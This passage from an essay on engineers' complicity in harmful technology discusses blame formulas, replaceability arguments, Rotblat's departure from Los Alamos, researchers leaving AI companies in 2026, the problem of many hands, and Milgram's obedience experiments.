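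Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, imagines that Manu clears picnickers from a park so that his workmates can play rugby, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. She objects that Kutz's principle would make the workmates accountable for this too. Kutz can reply that he excludes acts that fall outside any plausible version of the shared goal, such as spitting in a salad to prepare a rugby pitch. This reply is weaker in the siblings' case, because beating up a bully is a plausible, if bad, way to protect a child.

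Collins and de Haan suggest a compromise that suits teams of builders. The more the members of a group share intentions, influence one another and know about each other's plans, the more each is responsible for what the others do. They also distinguish what a person is to blame for from how much they are to blame for it. A programmer who helped choose the militia's targets may be to blame for the whole attack, while a contractor who fixed the date display may be to blame only for that contribution, or for nothing.

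### A formula for complicity

Lepora and Goodin's formula gives weight both to what people contribute and to what they want. As *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets it out,

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act could contribute to what someone else was doing, and knew that the other person's act was wrong. Lepora and Goodin also count what the helper could and should have known. If any of the three conditions is entirely missing, the helper bears no responsibility or blame.

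**Badness** is how bad the wrong itself is, which may differ from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In one of their examples, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress.

**Contribution** depends partly on how central the help is. Suppose a militia is planning an attack and will use the company's unit with probability 0.5, another company's unit with probability 0.3 and a lorry bomb with probability 0.2. The attack needs the company's unit only in the first case, so the unit's centrality is 0.5. If there were no other supplier and the militia used this company's unit instead, its centrality would rise to 0.8. Contribution also tends to be greater if few choices or accidents remain between the help and the wrong, if nobody can undo the help, and if the helper made the plan instead of following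 it. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it purely for pay, and both are complicit, though in very different roles.

**Shared purpose** is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants. A helper can share only some of the wrongdoer's aims, or share them only weakly.

Three invented cases each involve an attack on civilians with a badness of 0.8. In the first, an engineer adapts the navigation unit for a militia, knows about the planned attack and wants only the fee. In the second, a company sells its standard navigation unit to the public without thinking enough about misuse, and a stranger uses one in an attack. In the third, a volunteer who hates the victims translates a page of the manual for a militia that has plenty of other translators.

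| Case | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a tailored tool | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 |
| Company with a general tool | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |
| Eager translator | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46 |

On this account, the engineer is fifteen times as blameworthy as the company, but the translator is more blameworthy than either. Some people will find that absurd, since the engineer made the attack much more likely and the translator hardly affected its likelihood. Others will think that wanting civilians to die is worse than not caring whether they do.

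### Can blame be multiplied?

Multiplying scores makes sense only if zero means "none at all" and the ratios between scores mean something. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. Zero is easier to justify for the factors in the formula, since someone who contributed nothing is not an accomplice, and someone who couldn't have known about the wrong is not to blame for helping with it. The ratios are much harder to defend. One can reasonably say that the engineer was more responsible than the company, but nobody can measure whether she was three times as responsible, so the claim that she was fifteen times as blameworthy means very little.

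She scores higher than the company on responsibility and contribution, though, and they tie on the other factors. She will therefore rank above the company with any positive numbers that keep those comparisons the same.

The translator's place above the engineer is much less secure. If the translator's shared purpose were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the translator's blame would fall to about 0.28, below the engineer's 0.36. The engineer would be more to blame if the translator's shared purpose fell below about 0.39, or if the engineer's contribution rose above about 0.64. The formula also adds its two parts equally, so a point of shared purpose counts as much as a point in the other part. If it counted for less than about 0.78 of a point, the engineer would again be more to blame.

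The formula also gives odd results because badness does not affect the shared-purpose part. If the translator had helped steal a bicycle, with a badness of 0.01, the translator's blame would be 0.45, almost the same as for helping to kill civilians. One fix is to multiply shared purpose by badness as well. The translator's blame then falls to about 0.37 for the attack, barely above the engineer's, and to less than 0.005 for the theft.

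Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", according to the abstract of their book. Hugo Slim, a researcher on humanitarian ethics, calls the framework "a bit clunky" in a 2013 review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, but expects it to help people think through their options. His assessment seems about right. A builder can use the formula to check whether one plan is worse than another on every factor. When one plan is worse on some factors and better on others, the builder still has to make a judgement, which the arithmetic only hides.

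### Blame and justification

A builder couldn't decide what to do from the score alone, even if it were reliable, because the formula leaves out the good that the act achieves. Suppose the militia has captured a hundred villagers and will release them only if the engineer adapts the unit. She might be right to do it, even though she knows about the planned attack and would contribute a lot to it. A low score doesn't make an act right either, since a company might sell a gadget that does little good for anyone and contributes slightly to each of a thousand attacks.

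Lepora and Goodin therefore call the blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations may outweigh it. Slim mentions Oskar Schindler, who kept company with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. When Lepora was a doctor in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he later committed.

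Lepora and Goodin also say that accomplices have "a case to answer", which is closer to Duff's idea of being answerable and may seem less strange than blaming people for doing the right thing. Schindler owed an explanation for helping the German war effort, and he had an excellent one. It was a justification, because he knew what he was contributing to and did it for a good enough reason. By contrast, a supplier who was deceived about a customer may have done something harmful without a good enough reason, but has an excuse because they lacked the knowledge that would make them fully responsible.

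Help that was justified at first can also stop being justified as circumstances change. Lepora and Goodin think aid organisations were right to provide medical help when cholera struck the Rwandan refugee camps, even though the militias benefited. The case for staying grew weaker as the emergency eased and the militias kept control of the camps. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity Lepora later worked for, withdrew in late 1994, while other organisations stayed.

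## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

When the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the Rwandan refugee camps, it could expect other organisations to go on treating the sick. Builders who refuse dangerous work usually worry that others may do the harm instead. If the drone company's engineer won't adapt the navigation unit for a militia, the militia may find a freelancer within a month. According to the replaceability argument, her refusal would change very little. If the freelancer cared less about who got hurt, it might even be better if she took the job.

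### George the chemist

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism, abridged as *Against Utilitarianism* (Williams). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

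Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Unless the case is unusual in some way, they should tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who finds an army captain about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain will free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one, so utilitarians should tell Jim to shoot.

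Williams objected that these answers rely on negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses the job, any extra weapons his rival develops count against George as heavily as if he had made them himself. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. The rival's research would serve the rival's aims, even though George could have kept him out of the laboratory.

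Williams connected this with integrity, meaning the unity between a person's deepest commitments and their actions. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. A utilitarian George would have to treat it as one preference among millions and give it up whenever other people's plans made that better overall. Williams doubted that anyone could see a commitment that way and still have it.

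Williams's main complaint in the two cases was about how utilitarians reach their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes his later explanation that such examples remind readers of a theory's unreality. He denied that he was trying to refute utilitarianism by showing that it gives the wrong answers, though people often read the cases that way. He thought the utilitarian was probably, but not obviously, right about Jim. He wrote that many people would wonder whether taking the job could possibly be right for George, but he gave no proof that it was wrong. As Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) notes, he had nothing constructive to tell George except to consult his commitments, and a utilitarian will want to know whether those commitments are worth having.

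### Clean hands

Williams expected utilitarians to accuse someone like Jim of "self-indulgent squeamishness" for letting nineteen people die to spare his own feelings. He answered that this accusation works only on people who already treat their moral feelings as pleasures and pains to add up. George's disgust at the job is unpleasant, but it also expresses his belief that the work is wrong.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover, who judged acts by their consequences, starts his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), with a scientist in George's position. Glover objected that the scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, would cover almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he found the excuse very hard to refute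 if only consequences matter. He accepted that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong because of its consequences, and spent much of the essay showing that acts rarely make no difference.

One mistake is to treat a small difference as no difference. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the bandits still take all the food. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is as much as before. Similarly, an engineer who writes a hundredth of the code for a weapon can't claim she contributed nothing just because nobody could detect the effect of her work.

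This doesn't answer George, whose place someone else would fill completely. People often ask "What if everyone did that?", but Glover thought the question was no help. If "that" means working on chemical weapons, the answer is alarming, but if it means taking such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, nothing would change and George's problem remains.

Glover put more weight on side effects. George could look for useful research instead, while the rival might not care whether his work was useful. Refusing on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable among other chemists, and it would let George campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Williams had been sceptical of such appeals. He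 thought George's decision was too private to set much of an example, and that people often invoke remote effects only to reach a respectable conclusion. Glover partly agreed, conceding that the side effects may favour taking the job if George has no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work.

Glover was harsher about refusing whatever the consequences. He named this position after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. A strict consequentialist would answer that the refuser keeps his own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it. Glover suspected that we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a villager and still think he should have done it.

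That distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Williams. Someone who refuses in order to feel pure is putting himself first. George might instead refuse out of concern for the people the weapons would kill. Still, those people would presumably prefer that George, the less zealous chemist, take the job, and he owes them some explanation of why he let the other man have it.

Governments use the same excuse. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, by the political theorist James Christensen, reports an allegation that the then Prince Charles defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain didn't sell weapons, "someone else will". Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that such sales often do leave an oppressive regime's victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. As the title suggests, a sale can also do harm through what it expresses.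 For example, it can show a dissident that a democracy was willing to help the dissident's jailers by selling them rifles.

### How much does a refusal change?

Suppose the engineer's work for the militia would cause 100 units of expected harm. If she refuses, the expected harm is the probability that someone replaces her multiplied by the harm the replacement would do. With a probability of 0.9 and an equally able replacement, that is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so her refusal reduces the expected harm by 10 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

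| If she refuses | Expected harm | Compared with taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| An equally able person replaces her with probability 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 10 less |
| As above, but the delay prevents a fifth of the harm | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 28 less |
| Her skill is scarce, so the probability is only 0.4 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 60 less |
| The replacement is reckless and does 30 per cent more harm | 0.9 × 130 = 117 | 17 more |
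| As above, but her example has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project | 0.8 × 117 = 93.6 | 6.4 less |

Even the first row is a weaker excuse than it sounds. If the weapon would kill a thousand people on average, preventing a tenth of the harm would save a hundred lives, and few people ever make a career decision that matters so much. The fourth row, however, counts against refusing. At a replacement probability of 0.9, refusing makes things worse if the harm done by the replacement would be more than about 11 per cent greater. If it would be 30 per cent greater, the example she sets by refusing would need at least a 15 per cent chance of stopping the project to make up for it, and most refusals have a far smaller chance than that.

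Delaying a technology prevents harm only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a ceasefire or a new export ban. Otherwise, an attack that comes six months later may kill just as many people.

The table also leaves out what the replacement would do if he didn't get the job. If George takes it, his rival may join another weapons laboratory and be just as zealous there, in which case George hasn't slowed the research much. The comparison should also include what the person who refuses does instead. An engineer who turns down the militia and spends the year improving mountain rescue has done more good than one who spends it unemployed.

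These probabilities are all hard to estimate, and the person estimating them often wants the salary, which can bias the estimate. Raising the chance of replacement from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the benefit of refusing from 10 units to 1, and few people know their own replaceability that precisely. The figures also measure only consequences, whereas Kutz holds that a willing participant is accountable for the harm even if it would have happened anyway.

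### When one builder is enough

The replaceability argument is most convincing when many others are willing to build the technology. But sometimes only a few groups could build it, and most have decided not to. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

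Suppose ten laboratories could each make a mirror bacterium, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each laboratory studies the question independently and has a probability of only 0.1 of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

With twenty laboratories, the chance that at least one wrongly decides to build the technology would be about 88 per cent, even if none is malicious and each independently judges correctly nine times out of ten. This is because the most optimistic laboratory makes the decision for everyone.

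A lone builder who thinks the project is good should therefore ask why the others have held back. Suppose she starts with even odds that the project is good, and that she and the other builders are each right nine times out of ten. Her own judgement raises the odds to nine to one in favour. If one other builder has studied the question and said no, the odds fall back to even. If two have said no, the odds are nine to one against. She may still feel just as sure, but she has good reason to think the mistake is hers.

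The arithmetic exaggerates how far she should defer. Real builders read the same papers and share the same prejudices, so their nine refusals are not independent evidence. Others may also have held back because they lacked money or had never thought of the idea, and neither is evidence about whether the idea is good. But if they did consider it carefully, she should at least show them her evidence before going ahead. Bostrom and his colleagues also suggest that a group can agree in advance to follow a majority vote or leave the decision to an institution. These agreements matter most for acts nobody can undo, such as releasing an organism that reproduces.

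The curse also weakens the claim that someone else will build it anyway. If a laboratory is about to go ahead by mistake and stops, there is about a 39 per cent chance that none of the other nine makes the same mistake. A builder who treats her own enthusiasm as proof that rivals are about to act may therefore be wrong about them.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Pole working in Liverpool when the war began, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb for Hitler. He disliked the idea of building a bomb, but thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos with a group of scientists from Britain.

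In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and was doing much of the fighting against Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, and his superiors let him go on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

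There is no sign that Joseph Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb, which was ready in July 1945. The project employed many other able physicists, and because he left quietly, nobody at Los Alamos could follow his example. Measured by its effect on the project, his refusal achieved close to nothing at the time. Its effects came later, when he turned to medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

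Rotblat also described why others stayed. Some were curious to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were not troubled by moral scruples. A scientist who believed the bomb would save lives had a serious reason to stay that didn't depend on Germany. But people who had joined only to forestall Hitler had also lost their reason for being there, and nearly all of them carried on.

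### Leaving the AI companies

In September 2026, a similar public argument began over companies developing the most advanced AI. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. When he resigned from Anthropic, he said in a statement that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (reprinted in Revkin, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

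Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but this time important staff who stayed endorsed the warning. Coxon and Hubinger, who kept his job, seem to agree about the danger, so much of their remaining disagreement is about what leaving would achieve.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He argued that the public won't support slowing AI down while outsiders can't see the companies'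 most advanced work, and that outside checks could change this.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue" at the companies, especially their information and resources, but argued that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the replaceability argument as companies and countries use it. He argued that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because only it will use the technology morally, and that they can't all be right.

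Bengio could also offer researchers another place to work. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero lacked time and people, so he had an interest in persuading researchers to move, though he had made a similar choice himself.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the most detailed published case for joining such a company. In it, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who shares much of Bengio's fear, explained why he was going to help design Claude's character. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was that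 someone else might build it anyway.

Carlsmith nevertheless judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share its evidence, set an example for the industry and argue credibly for regulation. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic, though he noted that picturing that world also means picturing what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Even if the company did more harm than good, he thought some people could be right to work there, because their work might do more good than harm.

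He also considered the objection that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. On this view, perhaps Anthropic should behave as it wants every company to behave, and stop. Carlsmith answered that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint wouldn't make them hold back. That answer is reasonable for those competitors but less convincing for the ones that might stop if others did. Benton adds that companies would currently risk breaking competition law if they agreed to hold back together.

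The case for staying depends heavily on the job. Someone doing pretraining research, as Coxon did, makes the models more capable. If the company has a 0.9 probability of replacing him, his departure removes only a tenth of his contribution in expectation, but it may also sacrifice little safety work.

A safety researcher has a harder decision. Suppose her work lowers expected harm by 5 units but also raises it by 2, because safer models are easier to sell and the sales pay for faster development, for a net reduction of 3. If she leaves, there is a 0.9 chance that someone less careful replaces her, who lowers harm by only 1 unit and raises it by the same 2. That adds 0.9 units on average, so leaving raises expected harm by 3.9 units before counting what she does next. If she could lower harm by 4 units at a non-profit, she should go, but if she could lower it by only 3, she should stay. Bengio's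 letter is aimed at people who put safety first, whose replacements are most likely to be worse. His appeal is therefore strongest for those whose skills independent organisations badly need.

But the letter went to a whole profession, and the calculation for one person may not apply to a group. If 200 researchers left and only 50 outsiders could do their jobs, 150 posts would stay empty. A company might then slow down because it couldn't release its models responsibly, or it might release them with less testing. Nobody knows which would happen, and that is probably the most important fact in the dispute. Bengio's claim that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" doesn't settle the question, because someone who accepts it still has to find out whether leaving raises or lowers the risk.

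A public resignation can also draw public attention to a risk, which a quiet one can't. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's statement. Calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives also contributed to the surge. Still, it is the kind of effect that Glover had in mind and that Rotblat's promise of silence prevented.

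Some people stay in their jobs so that they can raise the alarm at a critical moment. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, argues that being close to the work helps people understand how the technology is developing. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sympathetic but doubtful, because companies may keep the crucial information for senior staff, an insider can probably raise the alarm only once, and the evidence may not be clear enough to convince anyone. These doubts are strongest for junior employees, who may stay for years without learning the crucial information.

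Money and friendship complicate these judgments. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, at least for now, partly because he could donate the proceeds. A reader objected that someone who helps to evaluate a model shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he would try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He also worried that working among people who share one outlook would change his views. Bengio's account of his own self-deception suggests that such worries are sensible and that intelligence does little to prevent self-deception.

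People who stay can at least decide in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if the company's restrictions or social pressure kept him from writing publicly as he wanted to. He also hoped that he would simply admit it if joining turned out to be a mistake. Rotblat had a more specific reason for joining, the threat of a German bomb, so he could tell when it no longer applied.

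## What happens when each question is left to a different person?

Unlike Rotblat, many builders know little about the purpose of the projects they work on. At the drone company, the engineer, the lawyer and the programmer could each answer their own question without learning what the other two know.

### The case for dividing the work

The most obvious reason to divide the questions is that they require different expertise. An engineer who understands sensors may have no training in export law, and a lawyer may be unable to tell whether the sensors will work in fog. Donald Christiansen, a former editor of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, writes in a column for IEEE-USA, an American engineers' organisation, that engineers are not necessarily good at predicting how people will misuse their products, or even interested in doing so. He argues that developers no longer control how a product is used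 once it is widely available, so the power to limit misuse lies with the public and its representatives. In a 1982 survey, 72 per cent of respondents said the IEEE should concern itself with how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but one who disagreed wrote, "We have no business interfering when we have no competence."

Dividing the work also leaves the final decision to people whom voters can remove, as Teller wanted for the hydrogen bomb. And it helps others catch experts who present their politics as technical findings. If the engineer's job is only to report on the sensors, her readers can check whether she has done just that. But division can also encourage this abuse. An engineer who fears drone attacks has more reason to slant her technical report if it is her only way to influence the sale than if the directors will also ask for her opinion.

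Some engineers and ethicists object to dividing the questions among different people. *Designing the Future* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2015) quotes Sujata Bhatia, a biomedical engineer at Harvard, who says nobody understands a technology's potential for misuse better than the engineer who designs it. In the same article, Deborah Johnson, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry on responsibility, complains that engineers keep hearing, in effect, "You're just a cog". She thinks they owe the public something in return for the privileges of their profession. Bhatia's point is a good reason to ask engineers about misuse, but not to let them decide alone, because an engineer can know that a drone can follow an ambulance without knowing how much risk a society should accept.

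### The problem of many hands

Suppose a buyer who claims to run a rescue service abroad is really a front for a militia. He has asked the engineer whether the unit can follow a moving vehicle, and asked the sales manager to leave out the flight log. The lawyer has noticed that the buyer's company is two months old, and the accountant that the payment came from a third country. Suppose also that 1 in 100 such buyers is a front, and that each clue is three times as likely to come from a front as from a real rescue service.

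Anyone who knows only one clue should put the chance that he is a front at about 3 per cent, which may seem low enough to carry on. Someone who knew all four, and could treat them as independent, would multiply the odds by 3 for each clue, raising them from 1:99 to 81:99, a 45 per cent chance. Because nobody at the company knows all four, each of the four people makes a fairly reasonable decision to carry on, and together they help to arm a militia.

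The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. If outsiders blame only the organisation, careless employees escape blame along with innocent ones. If they blame whoever is in charge, they may punish someone who couldn't have prevented the harm.

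*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that individuals can still answer for more than people usually assume, because the common excuses are weak. If "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excused one official, it would also excuse everyone else who could have done it, and nobody would be responsible. An oil executive cannot plead ignorance of a particular shortcut on a rig if the company's incentives to finish quickly made shortcuts likely. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options. But Thompson accepts that even after everyone has taken a fair share of the blame, the harm may be far greater than anything those individuals could reasonably answer for.

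The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought that claims of such a shortfall were often "too quick". They later distinguished a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The drone sale would be a void if every employee had done all that anyone could reasonably expect. It would be fragmented if the sales manager had to answer for removing the flight log and the lawyer for not looking into a two-month-old company. The second description seems more accurate and is probably the more common situation, so people who call every such case a void excuse the sales manager too easily.

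Companies often assemble AI systems from parts that other companies made, which increases the number of parties involved. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not know about it themselves, or it may arise only when someone combines their components. The last is the hardest to deal with, because the user would not hear about the danger even if every supplier were honest.

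*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists nine kinds of condition under which, it argues, accountability for AI cannot be achieved. That is too pessimistic for most cases, since somebody chose to combine the components and could have tested them together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* more usefully proposes keeping the user primarily responsible while also holding suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

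### Reading the words while someone else gives the shocks

Dividing responsibility among many people makes it harder to assign blame afterwards, and it may also make them more willing to do harm. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Each participant played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. For every mistake, an experimenter told the teacher to give the learner a stronger electric shock, from 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he complained, demanded to leave, screamed and finally fell silent. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 participants (62.5 per cent) continued to 450 volts.

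*The Perils of Obedience* describes another variation, in which the participant only read out the words while a second teacher, secretly an actor, gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 (92.5 per cent) continued to the end. A gap that large would occur by chance well under 1 per cent of the time. The participants said responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch. Milgram thought this arrangement was dangerously typical of complex societies, where it is easy to ignore responsibility if one is "only an intermediate link in a chain of actions".

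Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed both figures from Milgram's handwritten data sheets. They then combined 21 of his variations, with 740 participants, and found that an indirect role still predicted obedience after they controlled for 13 other features of the experiments. None of the ten psychology textbooks they surveyed mentioned the indirect variation.

However, only one variation gave participants an indirect role, and in that variation, unlike in the baseline, they also watched a fellow teacher obey. When actors playing fellow teachers urged the participant to obey but left him to give the shocks himself, 29 of 40 participants reached 450 volts. Some of the rise from 25 to 37 may therefore be due to the presence of an obedient fellow teacher rather than to the indirect role.

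Critics have also raised problems with the whole series. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, which analyses an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, reports that people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower average shocks than the doubters in 18 of 23 variations. Doubt is more likely to matter in the indirect variation, where a participant who suspected a trick had even less reason to object to reading out words. But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because Milgram's first published report, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), describes participants who sweated, trembled and stuttered, which people seldom do when they think no one is being hurt.

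Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought that obedient people come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Jarrett (2017) describes a newer theory, "engaged followership", that participants did harm because they believed in the cause, in this case science. If that is right, engineers who think their company is doing good may be at more risk of doing harm than those who merely do as they are told.

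In 2006 Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University replicated part of Milgram's work, using lower voltages and carefully screened participants. He found obedience only slightly below Milgram's level, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. His participants gave the shocks themselves, though.

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, studied indirect roles using real, mildly painful shocks. Participants in a brain scanner either decided whether somebody else should shock a victim for a small payment, or passed on the experimenter's order. In both roles, activity in brain regions linked to empathy was lower than in people who pressed the button themselves. The comparison is weak, because the button-pressers came from an earlier study. The scanner results also covered only 23 of the 40 people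 recruited. Twelve of those left out had given too few shocks to analyse, so the sample lost some of the people most reluctant to hurt anyone.

Teachers of ethics already apply this research to technical work. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports a lecture that compared the defence "I just do the mathematics" with "I was only following orders", and it treats Milgram's explanation of obedience as something he clearly demonstrated. That overstates the evidence, because the experiments showed what people did much more clearly than why. Engineers also have months to think and can talk to friends, which should make refusing easier than it was in Milgram's laboratory. But unlike his participants, they can be dismissed, and the person a drone kills may live on another continent, whereas Milgram's victim was within earshot. The exact rate of 37 in 40 is therefore a poor guide to how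 engineers would behave. The direction of the effect is still a good reason for worry, and studies of working developers give it some support.

### What developers say about their own work

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees, all but one of them men, worked at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

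Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Parnas, who later resigned from the missile defence panel, helped establish this principle in 1972 under the name "information hiding". It makes large systems manageable, but developers can also come to treat the people who use their module as another detail they needn't know about.

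Where developers placed responsibility depended on their position. One who made general tools compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then uses the pipe for gun barrels. He said, "I didn't make the gun." Another built machine translation demonstrations from components other people had written. He declined full responsibility for the components, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought that "final responsibility lies at the client's side". A third led a team that built virtual reality software for defence clients. He was much closer to the final use, but programme managers dealt with the clients, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

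Some of them wanted to know more. One wished his employer would tell him where people used his software and for what purpose. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but regretted having no chance to take part in it.

One developer did look beyond her module. A client had asked her team for "object tracking", and when she watched the videos it supplied, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have recorded their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. This worked, but it depended on one person happening to watch the videos, and nobody told the client or the company's managers what was wrong.

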